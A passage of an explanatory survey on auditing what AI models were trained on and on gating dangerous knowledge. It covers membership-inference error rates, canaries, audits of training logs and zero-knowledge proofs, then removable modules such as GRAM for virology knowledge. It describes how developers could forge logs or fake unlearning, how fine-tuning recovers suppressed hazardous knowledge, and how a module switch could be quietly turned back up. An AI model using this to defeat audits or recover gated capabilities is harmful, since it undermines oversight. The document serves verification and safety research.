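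The researchers then tested articles that were not in the training data but had a near-copy there. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the attack wrongly flagged 99.7% of them as training data. The researchers also removed near-copies with a similarity above 80% and retrained. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the attack still flagged 92% to 99% of absent articles whose remaining near-copies had a similarity of 50% to 80%. Paraphrases in different words caused far fewer errors (10%), so the problem comes mainly from shared wording.

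The test did reliably show that the model had trained on some version of the text (AUC 0.98). That may be enough if the near-copy is the person's own letter pasted into an email. But if it is another patient's letter from the same template, a positive result could lead the person to wrongly accuse the developer of using theirs.

### What a hit is worth

Suppose a test flags 5% of the records in the training data and 1% of the others, roughly as in the OLMo 2 experiment. If π is the probability that the letter was in the training data before anyone runs the test, a hit changes it to

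0.05π / (0.05π + 0.01(1 − π))

| Probability before the test | After a hit | After no hit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 49% |
| 10% | 36% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.96% |

A hit multiplies the odds that a letter was in the training data by five. If the person has good reason to suspect the developer, for example because the letters were in a folder the developer used for fine-tuning, a hit makes a strong case. If a letter had only a 1% chance of being in the data, a hit is wrong more than 95% of the time. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the new documents took up about 0.2% of the positions in the training data. If training documents are equally rare among the documents a tester checks, fewer than one in 100 flagged documents was in the training data.

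The right-hand column matters more to someone who wants proof that the developer never used the letters. A clean result lowers a suspicion of 50% only to 49%, so the developer can't offer it as evidence of innocence. These figures assume that the false positive rate is 1%. If near-copies raise it to 5%, a hit gives no evidence of whether the letter itself was in the data.

### Why nobody can measure the false positive rate

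The test's false positive rate is the probability that it would flag the letter if the developer had trained the model without that letter. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this rate can't be known for a large commercial model. Measuring it would require training such models repeatedly. Outsiders have neither the data nor the procedure to do this, and it would be too expensive even if they had both. Banaei and colleagues could measure error rates only because they controlled which documents went into the training data and the developer had published everything.

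Testers have tried to estimate the false positive rate from texts that the model can't have seen. The most obvious candidates are texts published after the training data was collected, but the model may treat these differently just because their topics and style differ. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces the difference, but it limits the test to a few weeks of material, and the developer may have collected the texts from a given source much earlier.

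Another proposed test compares the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to its unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in their text, because encyclopedias, reviews and fan pages often mention Harry Potter. The test would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained the model on the books.

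### Random strings with a known error rate

The false positive rate becomes calculable if the owner puts something random into the record before the developer can collect it. Suppose the clinic prints a random six-digit number on each letter. The tester computes how probable the model finds each of the million possible numbers in that position and ranks them. If the true number is among the top k of N, the tester concludes that the model trained on it. The false positive rate is then at most

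k / N

If the clinic drew the number at random and the model never trained on the letter, the true number is no more likely than any other to rank in the model's top k. It would therefore rank in the top 1,000 of a million possible numbers by chance at most 0.1% of the time. Showing this doesn't require training a reference model.

This canary can work even if the model never writes the number, unlike the canaries planted in memory stores. But the tester needs the model's token probabilities, which not every service provides. The number also must not appear elsewhere in the training data. If someone pastes the letter into a public forum, the model may learn the number there, and a high rank would show only that it trained on some text containing the number. A low rank proves little, because a single mention may affect the model too weakly to detect.

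Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. In the first, an owner publishes text with a watermark, a slight statistical preference for words selected by a secret key, and later tests whether the model has picked up the preference. In the second, the tester gets the model to reproduce a long, unpredictable passage, which would almost never happen by chance.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) tests data that has already been published, using random strings that were in it from the start. Code repositories and discussion sites contain many such strings, including file hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. Anyone can generate new strings of the same type and compare them with the published ones. Tests on open models with known training data identified the collections the models had trained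 on, with no false positives.

For example, a tester might take 50 identifiers from a collection and rank each among 99 fresh ones. If the model never saw the collection, about five should rank in the top ten by chance, and the probability that 15 or more do is about 1 in 13,500. As with canaries, copies elsewhere on the web can invalidate the test. A patient's letters may also contain no suitable identifier.

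All these methods are designed to catch a developer who used the data. Someone who wants proof that the developer didn't use it has to examine the training process, and the developer supplies the records of that process.

### Histories that a dishonest developer can invent

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that even someone with a model's complete weights can't determine for certain what it was trained on. Each training step averages the weight changes computed from a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. For example, if a model has a single weight that moves towards the average of the numbers in each batch, a batch of 2 and 6 moves it exactly as far as a batch of 3 and 5. An examiner therefore can't tell from the resulting weight whether the 6 was in the data.

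The same ambiguity affects a training log, which lists the data used at each step and includes checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. A developer could replace the batches that contained the letters with others that lead to nearly the same checkpoints, then present the altered log as the record of a model trained without the letters. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers a developer who uses such a log to deny a correct membership claim. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a verifier can audit only the procedure a developer used to train or unlearn a model, not the resulting weights.

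Forged logs have been less convincing in practice. A verifier who reruns a step on other hardware will get slightly different weights because of rounding, so some error is normal. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this error and found that existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who recomputes the steps and knows what error to expect would notice errors that large.

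Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason why good forgeries are hard to find. They consider all data points whose effect on the model is within a tolerance ε of the deleted point's effect. Under certain conditions on the model, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance divides this bound by 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. Random data will therefore almost never contain a suitable replacement. A forger searches deliberately, of course, but Dixit and colleagues argue that the replacements would look unusual enough for statistical tests to find.

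Neither result protects against a developer who cheats during a real retraining run. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied two common checks on a claim of deletion. In one, data owners plant misleading examples in their data, ask for them to be deleted and test whether the model still shows their effect. In the other, the owner or an auditor reruns every step of the claimed retraining. The paper showed that a dishonest provider can pass both checks and still keep information from the deleted data in the model, even if the auditor tolerates no error when rerunning the steps. A log can therefore be correct in every step without showing that the letters have no influence on the new model.

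### Audited training logs

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to a random seed before training. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so a dishonest developer can't pick whichever weights or order are convenient. After training, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.

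Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier reruns only a few suspicious segments and checks the rest with a test that needs less computation. A model's loss on a text, relative to its loss on unseen texts, drops most sharply just after the model has trained on it. If the log lists a text in the tenth segment, the drop should appear at the tenth checkpoint. The verifier can test this on a small sample of texts. In experiments with two kinds of language model, these methods caught all the published attacks they were meant to stop, with as little as 1.3% extra computation.

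Choi and colleagues offer these tools as practical checks without a formal guarantee, and assume the developer trusts the verifier with its data and weights. They say any check practical enough to run will almost certainly miss a log that misreports only a few data points. An audit might reveal that the developer had trained on a hospital's whole archive, but it would probably miss one patient's letters.

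The log must also belong to the right training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that verifiers obtain snapshots of weights from large training runs and demand a log of the training that produced each one. This would make it harder for a developer to show the log of a clean run and deploy a different model.

### Retraining only the affected part

Sharded training reduces the computation a developer needs to delete data honestly. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes the original version, known as SISA. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a model on each and combines their outputs. If there are 20 equal shards and the letters are in the seventh, the developer deletes them and retrains only the seventh model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of retraining all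 20. The new seventh model learns only from the rest of its shard, and the other 19 never trained on that shard, so no part of the combined system has trained on the deleted letters.

The developer must set up the shards before training, and each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. The method also assumes that the developer can find every copy. If a colleague's email in the twelfth shard quotes one of the letters, retraining the seventh model does not remove that copy's influence. The person still needs evidence that the retraining happened. Sharding reduces how much training an auditor has to check, but it doesn't make it harder for a dishonest developer to lie.

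### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the developer would not have to show an auditor the data. The developer first publishes a commitment to the training data and the weights, a short code that fixes both without revealing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the stated training procedure turns the committed data into the committed weights, and reveals nothing else. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and is designed to prevent the developer from substituting other batches that have a similar effect.

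Proving a whole training run is still impractical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image model far smaller than today's language models. The stage of OLMo 2's training that Banaei and colleagues repeated had 23,852 steps. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving that stage would take more than eight months.

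Besides a complete proof of the calculation, someone would also have to establish that the committed data doesn't contain the letters or a near-copy, and that the company runs the committed weights. The proof must also cover how the developer chose the order of the data, because the dishonest retraining that Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe can consist entirely of correctly computed steps.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove the model's loss on a text instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the text. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. The scheme proves nothing about the training data, but it could support a membership test on a model whose weights are secret. The person would know that the reported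 loss on their letter was genuine, but the error rates of membership inference would still apply.

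## Capabilities confined to removable parts of a network

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge for every user of a model, but a developer sometimes wants to keep it available to a few. A vaccine laboratory, for example, needs a model with detailed knowledge of virology, which could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose training one model that has this knowledge when it serves vetted laboratories and lacks it when it serves the public.

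AI companies currently train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations with classifiers and reserve some models for approved users. Refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the weights, where a clever prompt may still reach it. Restricting whole models gives a user either every capability or a model that is weaker at everything. Controlling access by capability would let the developer switch virology knowledge on or off for each deployment and leave everything else unchanged. Verifiers would then need to check only the configuration with virology off, to confirm that the knowledge is absent from it.

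### Models that never saw the material

A model trained on filtered data is the standard for judging whether removing part of a network removes a capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on subjects other than hazardous biology.

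Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the usual four-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so a model can beat chance without having that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than guessing in that format.

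The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text on hazardous biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, so O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting expert text. The dataset they used and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

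However, the filtered models answered questions about a paper well when the researchers put its abstract in the context window. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when a model was fine-tuned and then given an abstract. An agent with a search tool might therefore find information that its weights lack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a model could use this ability by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers. Access to virology knowledge would then depend on access to files, which an auditor can check in logs.

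Filtering whole documents is coarse. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the token-filtered model's error on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's.

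Filtering gives a model a single, fixed set of capabilities. A developer who wants five sets has to train five models, which is too expensive for the largest models.

### Controlling which weights a text can change

After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which tells how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts all the weights, so a virology paper leaves traces throughout the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed to control where those traces go. In its simplest form, the method changes weight k by

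−η · mₖ · gₖ

where η is the learning rate, gₖ is the gradient for that weight, and the mask mₖ is 1 if this text may change the weight and 0 if it may not.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues let the word "California" affect only one number in the hidden states of several layers. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although the researchers had not routed them there. They call this absorption. If a few labelled examples establish a place for a subject, related unlabelled material tends to collect there too. They also trained a small model on children's stories, routed some of the text about forests and trees to extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. When only part of the data was labelled, this removed the subject more effectively than filtering did.

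In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of each layer for the sensitive subject.

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as sensitive | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | General weights only | General weights only |
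| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the general weights by training a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leak amounted to about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. If they had only filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. Unlabelled Spanish text also produced its strongest updates in the reserved weights, which supports the idea of absorption.

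In a test on English Wikipedia, researchers removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an ordinary model took fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles hidden states, needed only 13 million. The masking required about 5% more computation.

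### Training GRAM step by step

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects that the developer can switch separately. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes the hidden state of one token at a time. GRAM keeps a large core MLP and adds a small module for each restricted subject. The layer computes

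h_out = E₁(h) + m₂·E₂(h) + … + m_N·E_N(h)

where h is the hidden state coming in, E₁ is the core MLP, the other E's are the modules, and each m is a switch set to 0 or 1. In the main experiments, every layer had 6,400 core neurons and four modules of 640 neurons each. The weights outside the MLPs are also part of the core.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The software takes a batch of text and reads its label.
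2. If the label is "virology", the core and the virology module predict the text together. The software always updates the module. It updates the core only with a certain probability, which was 0.5 in the main experiments.
3. If the text is general, the core predicts it, usually alone. With a probability of 0.2, the software also switches on one module chosen at random. It then updates everything that was switched on.
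4. After training, the developer switches on the virology module for the vetted laboratory and leaves it off, or deletes it, for the public.

Lowering the probability in step 2 keeps more virology out of the core, but the core then learns less that could help the module. The probability in step 3 controls how robust the core is to adding or removing modules, because it trains the core to work both with and without them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest case, in which the general weights stay frozen while the model learns from restricted text. In the paper's main experiments, about half of the restricted batches also changed the core.

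### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure each capability by how well the model predicts text on the subject. They compare its loss with the losses of an ordinary model at different points in its training on all the data. The compute ratio is

(steps the ordinary model needs to reach the tested model's loss) / (steps in the ordinary model's whole training)

The first number comes from a smooth curve fitted to the ordinary model's losses. Suppose its loss on virology papers after s steps is 6·s^(−0.1), and training lasts 20,000 steps. The loss is 2.39 after 10,000 steps and 2.23 at the end. If the GRAM model has a loss of 2.39 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5.

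A modest drop in skill can halve the ratio, because late in training it takes a large amount of computation to improve a model slightly. In this example, the model with a ratio of 0.5 has a loss only 7% higher than the ordinary model's, and it gives a typical token a probability about 15% lower. The ratio is therefore not the share of knowledge that remains.

Roland and colleagues varied both probabilities in tests on children's stories. When they raised the chance of updating the core on restricted text from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics left on, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 for topics switched off. When they never trained the core with a module on, it scored 0.98 on general stories by itself and 0.87 with a module added. Intermediate settings gave about 0.93 in both cases.

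If both probabilities were zero, restricted text could never influence the core, so deleting the modules would leave a model trained only on general text. A verifier could then rely on the training code and the labels. With the probabilities that Roland and colleagues used, virology papers change the core, so only tests can show how much virology it has kept.

### Four subjects in an 800-million-weight model

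For the main test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialized code.

GRAM was compared with three alternatives. Filtering meant training five models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one subject each. LoRA meant training a model on general text, freezing it, and then training a removable adapter for each subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes a finished model towards spreading its probabilities evenly on the forget set, the data it is meant to unlearn.

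The table shows the compute ratios that Roland and colleagues report, averaged over five configurations with either one restricted subject or none switched on.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

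MaxEnt had the lowest score on removed subjects until the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 0.5 million tokens from each subject. Its score then almost doubled, so it had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. GRAM's score rose by only 0.09.

The filtered models, the control that never trained on the restricted material, gained 0.05 from the same fine-tuning. GRAM ended 0.05 above them, a gap larger than the margins of error. Its core had probably kept a little of the restricted material, as expected if half of the restricted batches could change it. The attack was also small, using about 1/600 as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say it represents a limited adversary, and they expect larger attacks to recover part of the capability even from filtered models.

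The ratios behind these averages differ widely between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. If each subject's ratio is about the same in every configuration, the overall average of 0.54 implies a ratio of about 0.69 for virology when its module is off. The public version would then predict virology papers as well as an ordinary model does after roughly two thirds of its training.

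One likely reason is that the researchers removed Lisp from the general code but used educational web text, which probably includes a fair amount about viruses and computer networks. The filtered models were trained on the same web text, so GRAM can match them closely and still have a good deal of virology knowledge. Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of the web text itself and scored their models only on medical tokens, which may explain much of their far larger effect.

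The average error also understates the loss of specialist knowledge, because it counts every word, and most words in a virology paper are easy to predict without knowing any virology. In a sample sentence about a herpes virus, switching off the module raised the error on words such as "latency" and "viral", but hardly at all on ordinary words.

Deleting the LoRA version's adapters restores a filtered model exactly, because the base model trains only on general text and stays frozen afterwards. This is an advantage for a verifier that the table doesn't show. GRAM does better when users need several subjects at once. Its virology score fell from 0.98 with the virology module alone to 0.95 with all four modules on, while the LoRA version's fell from 0.95 to 0.78.

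Four switches allow 16 configurations, and these experiments cover six. The researchers also tried up to 20 modules on children's stories, which would allow about a million configurations. Nobody could test them all, so anyone making a claim about every configuration would have to assume that the modules don't interact in unexpected ways.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the training data along with the size. The compute ratios below come from configurations that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. Each cell shows the ratio on the removed subjects before and after fine-tuning.

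| Weights | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 → 1.05 | 0.70 → 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 → 0.79 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.45 |

GRAM's results stay close to those of filtering throughout, and the gap between removed and retained subjects widens as the models grow. A plausible explanation is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models gain more from the specialized papers and so lose more without them.

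The improvement after fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the attack used 0.5 million tokens at every model size, while the models and their training text grew. Those tokens equaled about 22% of the training text on each restricted subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a fixed supply of text would recover relatively less from a larger model, but the table can't show what would happen if that supply grew too.

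Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and that the ratio falls because the ordinary models they are measured against improve even faster. A regulator concerned with what the public could do with the model would therefore need an absolute limit. The results at 5 billion weights also come from single runs, and GRAM's score on virology, a subject it was supposed to keep, jumped to 1.51. The researchers attribute the jump to a change in how they combined updates at that size.

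### When half the labels are missing

Every method that sorts text by subject depends on labels, and a developer can't label trillions of tokens without mistakes. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM switched on all its modules for that text and updated all the weights.

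With all restricted subjects removed, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. The likely reason is absorption. Once the virology module has specialized, it contributes much of the prediction on an unlabelled virology paper, so much of what the model learns from that paper is stored in the module. The core learns less from the paper, so deleting the module removes more of the model's capability.

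Fine-tuning narrowed the gap, raising GRAM's ratio from 0.60 to 0.76 while filtering's stayed at 0.85. Some of GRAM's advantage therefore came from suppression that brief training could reverse.

The researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled half resembled the unlabelled half. A real classifier makes systematic errors. It might label journal articles correctly but miss laboratory notes or texts in other languages. The module would then have few labelled examples similar to the missed texts to help it absorb them. Roland and colleagues leave this case for future work.

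### A separate switch for every document

To remove one person's medical letters at their request, a developer needs a much smaller compartment than "virology". In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia and gave each of about 6 million articles its own combination of neurons. Every layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. The software uses an article's title to pick 100 neurons from the pool, so two articles have only 1.25 pool neurons in common on average.

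The shared neurons train on every article, so facts that appear in many articles collect there. Facts from a single article collect in that article's own combination of neurons, where other articles interfere less. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's combination, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared in others. It then closely matched a model retrained without the article. Both models could still produce some of the article's facts because these could be inferred from the rest of Wikipedia.

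Switching off a combination of neurons leaves its weights in place, and anyone with the model, the code and the article's title can work out which neurons to turn back on. The developer can permanently set those neurons to zero, but each neuron in the pool is used for about 75,000 articles, so the model would also lose a little of what it learned from many other articles. For a deletion request, it therefore matters whether the developer erased the neurons or only stopped using the combination.

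### Limits of modular removal

Some skills may be too closely connected to separate. Much of virology is ordinary biology, so a model with knowledge of cells, proteins and immune responses already has a large part of it. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible in such cases by any method, including filtering. Moving more biology into the module would make the public version safer but less useful to students and doctors.

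Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on any particular document. The GRAM experiments concern knowledge, so they offer little evidence that a removable module could contain a tendency such as deception.

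All of GRAM's scores measure text prediction. Loss usually tracks performance on practical tasks, but nobody has tested whether the public version gives less help with a laboratory procedure. The researchers also didn't turn their models into assistants, which takes further training on conversations and human preferences. That training could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it may never do so.

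The method also can't prevent a model from learning from its context, as the filtered models did from supplied abstracts. Roland and colleagues also posted the work on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could learn continually and work out missing knowledge. The reply was that it would, because the user would have to supply a lot of virology information and the company hosting the model could watch for it. The company can't do this when the weights are published, because people can run the model unobserved.

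### Is the served configuration the tested one?

Even if an auditor tests the model with its virology module off and is satisfied, customers have no evidence that the company serves that configuration. The configurations differ only in one switch per layer, which software could set differently for each request, so the auditor's account might get one version and other accounts another. The switch can also take values between 0 and 1, and Roland and colleagues found that turning it up gradually restores the capability without affecting general performance, so ordinary use would not reveal the change.

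Remote attestation can provide some of the missing evidence. It relies on a processor with a secret signing key that the manufacturer built in. The customer sends the server a fresh random number. The processor hashes the program it has loaded, and that program adds hashes of the weights and the switch settings. The processor signs these hashes together with the random number, which prevents the company from reusing an old report. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those the auditor recorded during testing.

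A matching report shows that a particular machine loaded the tested configuration, provided that the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has extracted the key. The attested program must also prevent the operator from changing the switches later. The customer's encrypted connection must end inside that program, because otherwise the company could forward the request to another machine. If the company has deleted the virology module from the public copy, the hash of the weights is enough to show that it is missing. If one copy serves both the public and the vetted laboratory, the auditor also has to examine the code that decides who gets the module.

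Verification is harder for a regulator than for a customer, who only wants to know how one machine handles one conversation. The regulator wants to know that no unapproved user can reach the virology module on any machine, and reports from a thousand machines can't rule out another that runs the full model without reporting.
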